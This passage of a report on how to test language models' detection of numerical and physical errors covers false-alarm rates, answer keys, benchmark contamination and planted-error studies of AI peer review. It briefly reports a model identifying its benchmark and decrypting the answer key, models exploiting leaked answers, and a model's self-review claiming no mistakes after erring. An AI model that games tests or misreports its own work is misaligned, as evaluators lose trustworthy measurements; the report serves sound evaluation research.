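Both models flag flawed texts at four times the rate they flag sound ones. Because there are 19 sound texts for every flawed one, that ratio would have to be 19 for half the flags to be right. A model that detects 80% of errors would then need a false alarm rate of no more than 4.2%.

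Thirty pairs are too few to confirm a false-alarm rate that low. A model with no false alarms on 30 sound versions could still have a true rate of 11%, and if it caught 80% of flawed texts, only 28% of its flags would be right. The model would have to read 88 sound texts without a false alarm to bring the upper end of the Wilson interval down to 4.2%. The additional sound texts don't need flawed partners, so they take less work to add because the tester doesn't have to plant errors in them.

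## Building an answer key that is correct and unseen

An answer key must be correct, and the model must not have seen it or the passages it covers before the test. These requirements sometimes conflict, because keeping the key private prevents outsiders from correcting it.

### Keys from calculation

Where a formula applies, as in the block passage, a calculated key is the most reliable kind, but it can still be wrong. Several physics benchmarks had faulty keys for problems with definite answers, and in Yang and Wang's steel-beam problem, the two independent solvers both relied on an unstated assumption. A second person can help guard against such errors by working out the answer from the passage alone, without seeing the key. If that person has to ask which of two values to use, the passage is missing a fact.

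No simple formula can predict whether a new alloy will superconduct, so the answer key for such a claim has to come from experts or a model.

### Keys from expert judgement

An expert answer key takes a lot of work to build. For SFBench, the June 2026 set of materials claims by Costello and colleagues, ten specialists wrote 197 claims: 61 about aerospace alloys, 60 about thin-film semiconductors, 47 about lithium-ion batteries and 29 about one family of superconductors. Each claim has an explanation and a score from −2 (infeasible) to +2 (feasible), where 0 means there is no strong argument either way.

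The team also tried giving the experts draft claims from a language model. The drafts slowed the experts down until the team limited the drafts to each expert's own field, and fewer than 10% of the final claims began as model drafts.

A second expert scored each claim and sent the author questions and suggestions. If one expert's score was positive and the other's was negative, the author reworded the claim and, if the comments warranted it, changed the score. The second expert then scored the claim again. Agreement between the two experts, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.56 to 0.74.

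Ordinary kappa, which Yang and Wang used for their two coders, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

This treats a disagreement between +1 and +2 as no better than one between −2 and +2. The quadratic weighted version uses the squared difference between the two scores instead:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance).

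Disagreements are squared, so a one-point difference counts as 1 and a four-point difference as 16. If both experts spread their scores evenly over the five levels, chance would give a mean squared difference of 4. A kappa of 0.56 then corresponds to a mean squared difference of 1.76, and a kappa of 0.74 to 1.04. Even after the revision, the two scores typically differed by about one point.

The 0.74 also somewhat overstates agreement. Only the claims with the worst disagreements went back for revision, and the same two people scored them again after one had read the other's comments. The clearer wording is a real improvement, but a third expert who hadn't seen the comments would have tested it better.

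Costello and colleagues then ran three OpenAI models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, three times each without web access. The newer models agreed better with the key, but none agreed with it as well as the experts agreed with each other. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so current models may have closed this gap. Their kappa is still unlikely to approach 1, because a model can hardly match one expert's opinions much better than another expert does. Each model also gave similar scores in all three runs (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), so asking the same model again would gain little, as with Fermi estimates.

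The experts found it much easier to write challenging infeasible claims than challenging feasible ones. For example, an expert could raise the share of one element in an alloy until the metal turns brittle, then claim that somebody used it for a job that needs a ductile metal. There is usually no paper on the new alloy, so a model has to reason about it, yet other experts readily agree that the claim is infeasible. New feasible claims tended to be either obvious or impossible to agree on without an experiment. One claim with a score of +2 is that a certain aluminium alloy can keep its grains to 10 microns or less during forming. The expert explained that commercial alloys already do so.

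The difference comes partly from what each verdict requires. One good reason is enough to show that a claim is infeasible, but a feasible claim has to hold up in every important respect. Likewise, a tester can certify that a passage is flawed by finding one wrong figure, but certifying that it is sound means ruling out every error. If the infeasible claims are also harder and less familiar than the feasible ones, a model can score well by rejecting whatever it doesn't recognise.

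### Keys from a model

A language model can write and label claims much faster. In *Matter-of-Fact*, Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025) used one to produce 8,400 claims from recent materials science papers. The model read each paper and wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false or infeasible, with evidence for each label. The researchers instructed it to use neutral wording and avoid words such as "not", so that the phrasing wouldn't reveal which claim was false.

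A materials scientist checked 100 of the claims against their source papers and agreed with the model's label on 93. Half of the claims are true, so chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.86. Agreement rose to 99% after the expert saw the model's labels and explanations, mostly because the expert had missed evidence in the papers on the first check. The Wilson interval for the 99% figure is 95% to 99.8%, so as many as 5% of the labels, or more than 400, could be wrong.

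The scientist had a paper containing the answer, while the SFBench experts had to judge claims that nobody had tested, so the kappa of 0.86 doesn't make this key better than the SFBench one. A key taken from papers also contains their errors, and many of the false claims in such a set are not physically implausible. If a material superconducts at 60 kelvin, a claim that it does so at 77 kelvin is false, but a reader who hasn't seen the measurement may have no way to tell.

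Jansen and colleagues also had models judge the claims using only information from before each paper appeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, judging 72% correctly. It rejected 56% of the false claims and 13% of the true ones, which correspond to the detection and false alarm rates of a plausibility test. All the models scored 11 to 19 percentage points lower on claims about quantities than on qualitative ones. These models are old, but their difficulty with numbers is a reason not to let a model alone write the answer key for planted numerical errors. A model can propose errors for the tester to confirm by calculation.

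### How a model can meet the answer

The most obvious way a model could have seen the test items and their key is in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which covers 20 benchmarks, reports that some base models can reproduce whole test questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

A model can also have an advantage if its training data contains only the unaltered original, for instance if a tester takes a published article about the block and changes 0.82 kWh to 820. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how detailed such memories can be. SWE-bench Verified consists of programming tasks taken from public software projects. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter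 that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's history.

A tester can look for such memories by hiding a detail that nobody could infer from the rest of the text and asking the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used a similar check on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models guessed hidden parts of newly generated problems much less often than hidden parts of older benchmarks. Searching the training data for matching text, where possible, is not enough because contamination, according to *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), ranges from exact copies to texts that share only the meaning.

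Finally, a model with web access can find the answer during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested an open research agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions. In MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, the agent retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. When the agent found a leaked answer, its accuracy rose from 19% just before to 79% one step later.

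### How much exposure raises scores

The table compares scores with less and more exposure to the answers.

| Study and model | Difference in exposure | Less exposure | More exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues, o4-mini | Search limited to papers older than the claim's source, or unlimited | 71% | 90% |
| Jansen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Same | 71% | 87% |
| Jansen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Source paper newer or older than the model's training data | 66.1% | 67.2% |
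| Wang and colleagues, Tongyi on MedMCQA | Questions with leaked answers left out, or included | 85% | 87% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp | Leaked pages blocked for 11 questions, or available | 86.6% | 86.8% |

The first two rows show by far the largest effect, because the unlimited search could return the paper a claim came from. This is the closest case to planting an error in a published text and letting the model search for the original. Whether the model might have trained on the paper made almost no difference. That comparison is rough, since papers from different years may differ in difficulty, but these models apparently remembered little of what a single paper reported.

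The other effects are small partly because the models could often answer without the leak. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic found 11 questions that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered in an unintended way. The model still got 8 of them right after Anthropic removed the leaked pages. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without it.

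Wang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the gap between the search agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those where its searches returned no suspicious web address (20.8%). The two sets may differ in difficulty. The agent found an explicit answer to only 3 of the 149 questions, so leaked answers can have added at most 2 percentage points to its score.

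Two recent papers disagree about whether contamination changes how models rank. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 models' results on original and paraphrased questions and found that most of the inflation was the same for all of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave models no credit for leaked questions, which lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. The first paper used results released in 2024, so contamination may have worsened since. Removing all credit for leaked questions also exaggerates the effect, because a model may be able to solve a question it remembers. Even equal inflation would be a problem for a plausibility test meant to measure a model's actual detection rate and not just its rank.

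### Why famous errors make poor items

The tenfold error about black plastic kitchenware and NVIDIA's half a million tons of copper are both poor test items because models may have trained on discussions of the mistakes. A web search also finds the corrections in seconds. A new famous error would be usable only briefly. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a set of questions for search agents, leaves out widely reported events because developers can update a model with them within days.

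If a model catches a famous error, the tester can't tell whether it remembered the correction or noticed the problem. A miss is more informative, because the model failed even though it may have seen the correction. Famous errors are better used as ideas for new passages. For example, the probable slip from pounds to tons in NVIDIA's text would work just as well in a passage about the steel in a bridge, with unpublished figures.

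### Remedies and what they cost

Each of these remedies blocks some routes but not others.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written claims | Memory of the item or an original | Experts' time, and protection ends once the claims are public |
| Seeded generator | Memory of particular figures | Many items of the same few types |
| Private test set | Training on the items and finding them online | Outsiders can't check the key |
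| Canary string | Accidental training on the test files | Depends on developers filtering their data |
| Dated items | Memory of facts newer than the model | Items expire and need replacing |
| Variation engine | Memory of a fixed answer | Some new values may make the problem unphysical |
| Invented physical world | Memory of the relevant laws | Slow to build, and doesn't test real physics |

Newly written items are not completely safe from search. Some SFBench experts adapted claims from papers they had recently read, so an agent that finds the source paper would have an advantage.

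*M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, publishes models' scores and some sample questions but keeps the actual test questions secret. Secrecy is harder to maintain when the model runs on a company's servers, because every test sends the questions to the company. Costello and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers give their system to the evaluator, who runs it on the hidden data, but companies are unlikely to do this with their best models.

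A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the tester adds to every test file so that developers can recognise the files and keep them out of the training data. It doesn't help if somebody copies the questions without the string, and it doesn't stop a model from searching for the questions. OpenAI also recommends password protection. Encryption can fail against a capable model if the means to decrypt the files are public too. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Claude identified the test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

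The best evidence for using recent items comes from *LiveBrowseComp*. Without tools, one model correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in the older BrowseComp at least once in four attempts. On 335 new questions about obscure facts less than 90 days old, no model got more than 2% right without tools. Vetting the questions took a lot of work, because three people had to try each one, and the team discarded it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. A plausibility test benefits from recent texts when the tester plants errors in published documents, but it doesn't need recent facts, because the laws of physics don't change.

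The tester can also block web access during the test, but the results are then weaker evidence of how the model performs for users who let it search. If search is part of the test, the tester needs a record of every page the model opened. Wang and colleagues found that commercial research agents list the pages they visited but don't reveal all their searches and intermediate steps.

### A variation engine for physics problems

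A variation engine takes an existing problem, changes its numbers and recalculates the answer. *ABench-Physics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses one on 100 moderately difficult problems and also includes a fixed set of 400 harder ones. Each of the 100 has three variants, and a model gets credit only if it solves all of them to within 1%. Across 15 models, scores averaged 22.5 percentage points lower on the variants than on the originals, which the paper attributes to memorised patterns.

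The stricter scoring could explain the whole drop. OpenAI's o3 solved 79% of the original problems. If it had the same 79% chance on each variant, independently of the others, it would solve all three 49% of the time (0.79³). It scored 51%. The other 14 models also beat their predicted scores, by larger margins. To measure memorisation, a tester should compare accuracy on the originals with accuracy on single variants.

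### Invented physical worlds

A model can't rely on remembered answers in a world with different laws. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro everyday descriptions of such worlds and asked them to infer the rules, state them precisely, predict new cases and review their own work. Each model went through every world five times, for a total of 45 trials.

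| World | Rule | Trials passed |
|---|---|---|
| F = mv | Force sets a body's speed, not its acceleration. | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | Bodies seek their natural place and heavier ones fall faster. | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. | 0 of 15 |

The scoring was strict, since a single failed step failed the whole trial. In Decay World, the models got the direction of change right in all 60 numerical predictions but got its size wrong in 23, typically by going back to ordinary physics. In one of the study's descriptions, a weight on a spring swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, as the 1% rule requires. A model that instead assumes the *energy* shrinks by 1% per second would predict about 6 cm, because the energy depends on the square of the swing.

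In 30 of the trials, the model made a mistake in an earlier step, and in 22 of those its review reported no mistakes. The model may be worse at detecting its own mistakes than errors planted in someone else's text.

Invented worlds take a lot of work to build and grade. Zhang had to write the observations and pass criteria by hand, and people had to settle disagreements between the two models that judged the answers. Tests set in invented worlds also don't measure knowledge of how real blocks, cables and radars behave, which users need and a plausibility test should cover. They are most useful as a supplement, to show whether a model can apply an unfamiliar rule.

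### A generator for the block passage

A small program can produce both the passages and the answer key for errors that a formula can reveal. Here is one way to write the program for the block.

1. Draw a mass m and a height h at random.
2. Calculate the stored energy, m × g × h, convert it to kilowatt-hours and round it to two significant figures.
3. Find three more combinations of mass and height that store 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much.
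4. Combine each of the four set-ups with each of the four energies, and record in the key which combinations are sound.

With the original 12 tonnes and 25 m, the program might produce this grid:

| Set-up | 0.82 kWh | 8.2 kWh | 82 kWh | 820 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tonnes, 25 m | Sound | 10× too high | 100× too high | 1,000× too high |
| 40 tonnes, 75 m | 10× too low | Sound | 10× too high | 100× too high |
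| 120 tonnes, 250 m | 100× too low | 10× too low | Sound | 10× too high |
| 600 tonnes, 500 m | 1,000× too low | 100× too low | 10× too low | Sound |

The first row alone would give one sound text and three with errors of different sizes, but a model could spot those errors just from the large numbers, as it could with the extreme numbers in Yang and Wang's first set of pairs. In the full grid, each energy and each set-up appears in one correct text and three incorrect ones.

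The template should say "12 tonnes of weights" instead of "a single 12-tonne block", because a single 600-tonne block on one hoist would raise a separate question about the cables. It should also leave out any other sentence that depends on the energy, such as one saying how many homes the module can supply. The tester should calculate a few answers by hand, since a mistake in the program would affect the whole key.

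The program starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same passages. The tester can publish the program but keep the seed secret until the test is over, then release it so that others can reproduce every item. However, a developer could use the published program to train a model on millions of similar passages. The tester also needs a template for each kind of error, since the block passages cover only one. For a heat engine, for example, the program could pick two temperatures at random, calculate the efficiency limit and state an efficiency well below or well above it.

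### Harmless edits to the sound versions

A planted error can leave traces unrelated to physics. If the tester changes a number in a published article, the new sentence may not quite match the style of the rest, or the number may have more digits than those around it. If only the flawed versions have been edited, a model could learn to detect editing.

The tester can fix this by editing the sound versions in the same way without making them wrong. In the block passage, changing 12 tonnes to 15 and 25 m to 20 leaves the energy at 0.82 kWh, because 15 × 20 and 12 × 25 are both 300. The tester could also safely change the efficiency from 85% to 83% or use a different word for the hoist. In the grid above, three such variants of each sound passage would give 12 sound texts to match the 12 flawed ones. The flawed versions should get similar harmless edits, so that the number of changes doesn't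 reveal which texts are flawed.

These edits can also reveal whether a model has memorized the original. If the model changes the module's lift from 15 tonnes back to 12, it is comparing the passage with a text it has seen before. The tester should then discard the item for that model, even if the model also catches the planted error.

To check for remaining traces, the tester can replace all the numbers with blanks and ask a model which version contains an error. If the model is right much more than half the time, something other than the physics is revealing the error.

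## Testing on whole scientific papers

The block passage is three sentences long, so a tester can check all of it. A scientific paper may contain hundreds of numbers and equations, and the evidence against one of them may be ten pages away or in another paper. Published papers may also contain errors that nobody has found yet, so a tester who plants an error in one can't assume that the rest is correct, or that a model is wrong when it objects to something else.

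### Two errors in the black plastic study

A 2024 study looked for flame retardants, chemicals that make plastic harder to ignite, in black plastic household products. It estimated that a person who cooks with contaminated utensils takes in 34,700 nanograms of the flame retardant BDE-209 a day. The authors compared this with the US reference dose of 7,000 nanograms a day per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram adult, they multiplied 7,000 by 60 and got 42,000 instead of 420,000.

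The Los Angeles Times (2024) reports that Joe Schwarcz, director of McGill University's Office for Science and Society, found the mistake. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024), in *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'*, then withdrew their statement that the intake would approach the reference dose. In a second corrigendum, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) also corrected the intake figure, lowering it to 7,900 nanograms a day and explaining that they had misinterpreted a formula from a 2018 study.

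| Version | Estimated intake (ng/day) | Reference dose for 60 kg (ng/day) | Intake as a share of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 34,700 | 42,000 | 83% |
| First correction, 2024 | 34,700 | 420,000 | 8.3% |
| Second correction, September 2025 | 7,900 | 420,000 | 1.9% |

Suppose a tester in early 2025 had used the original study as the flawed version and the corrected one as the sound version. A model that objected to the 34,700 in the corrected version would have been right, but the tester would have counted the objection as a false alarm.

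The two errors also need different checks. Anyone can redo the multiplication from the study itself, but to find the other error, a reader has to open the 2018 study and see how its formula works. FlowingData sensibly argues that an exposure of 80% of the safe limit should have prompted a double check. But a rough sense of magnitudes would not have exposed the mistake, because 83% of a limit is a possible result.

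### The Black Spatula Project

According to Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025), researchers quickly showed that an AI model could have spotted the multiplication error in seconds, but they already knew there was an error. Steve Newman, a software engineer and entrepreneur, founded The Black Spatula Project to learn how many errors models can detect in scientific papers more generally, and how serious those errors are.

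By early 2025, the project had analysed around 500 papers. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* puts the cost at 15 cents to several dollars per paper, with models such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5. In a passage quoted by the blogger lennxa, the Nature article reports that the system was wrong about an error around 10% of the time, which is a precision of about 90%. heise online calls the 10% a rate of false alarms, but the share of sound papers that the system wrongly flagged could be much higher.

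False alarms on single numbers add up over a whole paper, as they do with Fermi estimates. If a model has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to each correct number, independently of the others, it will raise two false objections on average in a flawless paper with 200 numbers, and it will wrongly flag 87% of such papers. The number of false objections per paper is usually more informative than the share of papers with at least one.

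A precision of 90% also doesn't show how many errors the system missed, because nobody knew how many the 500 papers contained. Even precision was hard to measure, because experts had to check the alleged errors, and Newman described finding those experts as the project's greatest bottleneck.

### Five sets of planted errors

Planting errors in a paper avoids the problem of not knowing how many there are. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues had language models alter machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted four types of error in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The other three sets of planted errors come from *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) and *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which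 is mainly about errors that were already in published papers.

| Study | Planted errors | Task | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713, one in each altered paper | Name up to ten passages that contain errors | 39% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177, based on 15 papers | Write a referee report | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180, based on 15 papers | Write a referee report | 81% |
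| Litvak | 100, in ten psychology papers | Review the paper | 71% |
| Fang and colleagues | 115, one in each paper | Write a review | 27% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90, based on five papers | List objective mistakes | 60% |

These rates reflect the difficulty of the tests as much as the ability of the models. In Litvak's first version, the errors were so basic that the models caught nearly all of them immediately. Testing on that version alone would have made AI review look almost perfect. Litvak then made the set harder over several rounds, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes.

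Xi and colleagues instead selected errors that were hard to find. They had GPT-5 write 9,154 errors, and a fresh copy of GPT-5 discarded most of them as too easy. After this and some technical checks, 1,358 remained. GPT-5 found 726 of these when it searched the altered papers, and Xi and colleagues discarded those too. They did the same with errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, although far more of those survived. In the final test, GPT-5 found 31% of its own remaining errors and 44% of Gemini's. The overall detection rate of 39% therefore applies to errors that a strong model had already missed once, and shouldn't be read as the share of serious errors that GPT-5 catches.

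The 39% is also the success rate with up to ten guesses. The passage that GPT-5 ranked first contained the planted error only 9% of the time. GPT-5 usually named about nine passages, and nobody checked whether the ones without the planted error contained real errors from the original papers.

### Numerical and physical errors

The audit by Zubeldia and colleagues is the most useful of the five for physics. They chose papers newer than the training data of every model they used, so the models could not have memorised the originals. They made three altered copies of each paper, each with four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one general error, such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical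 errors. Three language models from different companies judged whether each review had identified each error.

One numerical error changed a calculation's running time from 4 minutes to 6. The paper said the method was about 200 times faster than another that took 13 hours, and 13 hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes. Another error changed "14 dwarf spheroidal galaxies" to 140 in the abstract, while the body still listed 14. One of the mathematical errors added a mass to a logarithm, which dimensional analysis would expose.

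The results don't separate dimension errors from other mathematical errors, and a few physical errors are in other categories. For instance, one altered sentence called an energy the lower bound for cosmic-ray protons instead of the upper bound. Zubeldia and colleagues counted this as a citation error because it reverses the cited work's conclusion, but a reader who knew the physics could catch it without reading that work.

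The audit compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. The table shows the percentage of numerical and mathematical errors that each system caught in the astrophysics papers. Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs, used Claude Opus 4.7 here.

| System | Numerical, short request | Numerical, long instructions | Mathematical, short request | Mathematical, long instructions |
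|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 80 | 74 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 79 | 33 | 55 |
| Claude Code | 42 | 91 | 19 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 58 | 2 | 45 |

Each figure is based on about 45 errors, and most figures have a margin of error of 8 to 19 percentage points, but the largest differences are far too big to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 apparently checked the numbers without being told to. The other models could find many more errors than they reported in response to the short request, so most of those misses didn't come from a lack of knowledge.

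Access to tools did not help until the instructions called for checking. After the short request, Claude Code read the paper and replied without running calculations, although it could have. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 longer Python scripts over the 60 astrophysics reviews, so most reviews had none. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 23 points on numerical errors from the instructions without any tools. The instructions therefore probably accounted for more of Claude Code's improvement than the scripts did.

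Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own system, SKEPTHICAL, which uses models from three companies and checks equations and sums with software. It had the best overall result on astrophysics, 71%. It caught 80% of the numerical errors and 74% of the mathematical ones, but GPT-5.5 did equally well on both with a one-sentence request. SKEPTHICAL's lead came from general errors and from citations, where it was the only system that always opened the cited papers. For detecting physical implausibility alone, it has no clear advantage, although its calculations are easier to inspect.

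The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors and generally did better on blatant ones. Some of the subtle errors may have been impossible to find. In one, a table entry was changed from 47,279 galaxies to 47,269, and the stated evidence against it was the abstract's total of about 290,000, which is rounded to the nearest ten thousand and so can't reveal a change of ten. The severity labels are also inconsistent. Changing 290,000 galaxies to 29,000 was labeled clear and changing 14 to 140 was labeled blatant, though both are tenfold errors.

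Most of the numerical errors contradict another number in the same paper, so a model can catch them without knowing physics. To measure physical judgment, a tester has to make the wrong number consistent throughout the paper. If a paper about the lifted block gives its energy in the abstract, two tables and the conclusion, changing it to 820 kWh in only one place tests whether the model compares the numbers. To test whether the model recalculates m × g × h, the tester has to change the energy everywhere, along with any cost or efficiency that depends on it.

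### What the models missed

ProReviewer, a small model trained to review papers, had the best detection rate in Fang and colleagues' test, at 27%. As it reads, it logs claims, open questions and findings, and uses the log to choose what to examine next. The best competing system used a much larger open model and reached 21%. None of the systems used a leading commercial model, which may explain part of the gap between these rates and those in the audit. The systems were also writing ordinary reviews, and an error counted as detected only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses.

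The log makes it possible to see where ProReviewer went wrong. Fang and colleagues examined 50 misses for each of the three kinds of planted error:

- When a *result* was wrong, ProReviewer had failed to compare an altered value with the relevant table or figure in about half of the misses. In one case, a changed table entry meant that a method no longer beat its rival, but the log still recorded the claimed improvement as supported.
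- When a *conclusion* was wrong, the log had recorded the inconsistency in 44% of the misses, but the final review left it out in favour of complaints such as missing comparisons.
- When a *finding* was wrong, the hardest errors reversed cause and effect. These made up 12 of the 50 misses, and only three of the 12 received even a vague mention.

ProReviewer reported 27% of the wrong conclusions in its final reviews. If it had detected 44% of the 73% it did not report, it detected 27% + 0.44 × 73%, or about 59%, of them altogether. A tester who read only the final reviews would greatly underestimate its ability to detect such errors.

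Physical explanations can also reverse cause and effect. "The foam stays cold because little heat gets through" and "little heat gets through because the foam stays cold" use the same words, and neither breaks a conservation law. A test would need a separate category for this kind of error, because neither a dimensional check nor a Fermi estimate could reveal it.

Deleted information was the hardest kind of error to catch in Litvak's psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. In one, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Although omissions are a fair test of a reviewer, they are a poor test of whether a system can detect physical implausibility, because a text with a missing fact is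 incomplete but not necessarily wrong.

Different models found different errors. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 of the 100, and adding two commercial tools raised this to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Asking several models is more useful here than for Fermi estimates, because only one model has to find an error. But the systems in Litvak's results table also made more than 3,600 comments on ten papers. Many of the comments were presumably duplicates, and nobody checked how many were right.

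### Unaltered papers are not sound papers

Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review an unaltered copy of every paper. SKEPTHICAL made 106 objections to the 15 astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. The adjudicators, mostly language models, judged only three of these clearly false. The share of false objections on astrophysics was below 9% for every system except two small open models.

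If the adjudicators were right, the supposedly sound papers contained many minor faults. A careful model would then correctly flag nearly every unaltered copy, which makes the usual false alarm rate almost meaningless for whole papers.

The low shares also depend on generous marking, because objections that the adjudicators found ambiguous stayed in the total but did not count as false. The adjudicators' votes on general objections to unaltered papers correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 for votes on whether a review had found a planted error. For planted errors, they only had to match the review against an answer key, while for general objections they had to decide whether an expert's paper was wrong.

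Mathematical objections were the least reliable. The adjudication rejected 30% of them for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. Part of SKEPTHICAL's own software did the adjudication, so any blind spot in that software could affect both its reviews and its score. A human expert should check a sample of these verdicts, particularly where an objection depends on a physical assumption.

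Errors can also enter when software converts a paper into text. Bianchi and colleagues describe a formula that correctly gave a rate of 1/√n. The conversion lost the square root, and their checker then objected to 1/n. In a physics paper, a lost minus sign could turn 10⁻³ into 10³, a millionfold error absent from the original. A tester should check the text the model received before counting such an objection as false, because the model may have reasoned correctly about a corrupted number.

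### Errors that nobody planted

Bianchi and colleagues ran the largest study of natural errors. Their checker used GPT-5 twice, first to list objective mistakes and then to remove false positives. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published AI papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper.

The researchers checked 316 of the flags, from 60 papers, and confirmed that 263 were mistakes, a precision of 83%. They picked the 60 from papers with at least one flag that the checker rated as potentially serious, so its precision on other papers may differ. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers considered 86 substantive.

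One confirmed mistake resembles the errors in a plausibility test. A paper gave the size of a data set as 30 million phrase pairs, when it has about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the correct figure must have come from its training. It might have missed the same hundredfold error for an obscure data set.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on SPOT, a data set of 83 published papers with 91 known errors. Each error was serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and the paper's own authors had acknowledged it. The best model found only about 21% of the errors. Experts who examined the replies found that even the strongest models made mistakes resembling a student's misconceptions. The tested models are now more than a year old, and some of the errors concern images, such as a figure that duplicates another, so this rate is a poor guide to how well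 current models catch wrong numbers.

More recent systems seem to find errors that people had long missed. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) describes the technology as adept at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. These discoveries show that a system can find real errors, but calculating its detection rate and precision also requires counts of the errors it missed and the false objections it raised.

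The task matters for natural errors too. University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* reports that researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise concerning papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received relatively high scores. A user could easily take a high rating to mean that the paper had no errors.

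### Combining planted and natural errors

Planted errors have a known number and position, so a tester can calculate a detection rate. But they may be easier to find than natural errors. An error in a published paper got past its authors and usually several reviewers, while planted errors often haven't been through a similar check. Planted errors also reflect the habits of whoever wrote them. Litvak spread 100 errors evenly over a list of categories, although some kinds are presumably much more common than others in real papers.

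Natural errors are closer to what users face, but a set of them contains only those that somebody discovered. If people find simple arithmetic errors more often than wrong physical assumptions, a set built from corrections will contain too many arithmetic errors. A model that does well on it may still miss the errors that people miss.

Combining the two approaches gives an estimate of how many errors the papers contain. Bianchi and colleagues also tested their checker on 90 planted errors, and it found 60% of them. If its precision of 83% holds for all 2,500 papers, it found about 3.9 real errors per paper (4.66 × 0.83). If it also found 60% of the natural errors, the papers contain an average of about 6.5 errors each (3.9/0.6). With only 90 planted errors, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, which would put the average between about 5.5 and 8. If natural errors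 are harder to find than planted ones, the true number is higher.

Two checkers can provide another estimate without any planted errors. Suppose that they find n₁ and n₂ confirmed errors in the same papers, with m in common. If they work independently, the second finds the same share of all N errors as it finds of the first checker's errors, so

m / n₁ = n₂ / N, and therefore N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

If one checker finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. Language models tend to miss the same errors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. In Litvak's set, comparing the systems would not have revealed the seven omissions that they all missed. A model and a human expert should miss errors more independently.

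An expert can check every line of a long worked solution, yet the solution still has enough correct steps to hide an error. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions of this kind, with flaws annotated by experts. A tester who can't afford to have specialists read whole papers could start with these, although a worked solution lacks the abstract, tables and citations in which a paper can contradict itself.

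Before planting an error in a whole paper, a tester can have several models and at least one expert review the unaltered copy, and correct the errors they confirm or record them in the answer key. The tester then plants one physical error, changes every number that depends on it, and tests the two versions as a pair. None of the five planted-error studies tested the same error in both a short passage and a full paper, so they don't show how much length affects detection. A tester can measure this by putting the same paragraph about the lifted block into a one-page summary and a 12-page paper and comparing the detection rates.
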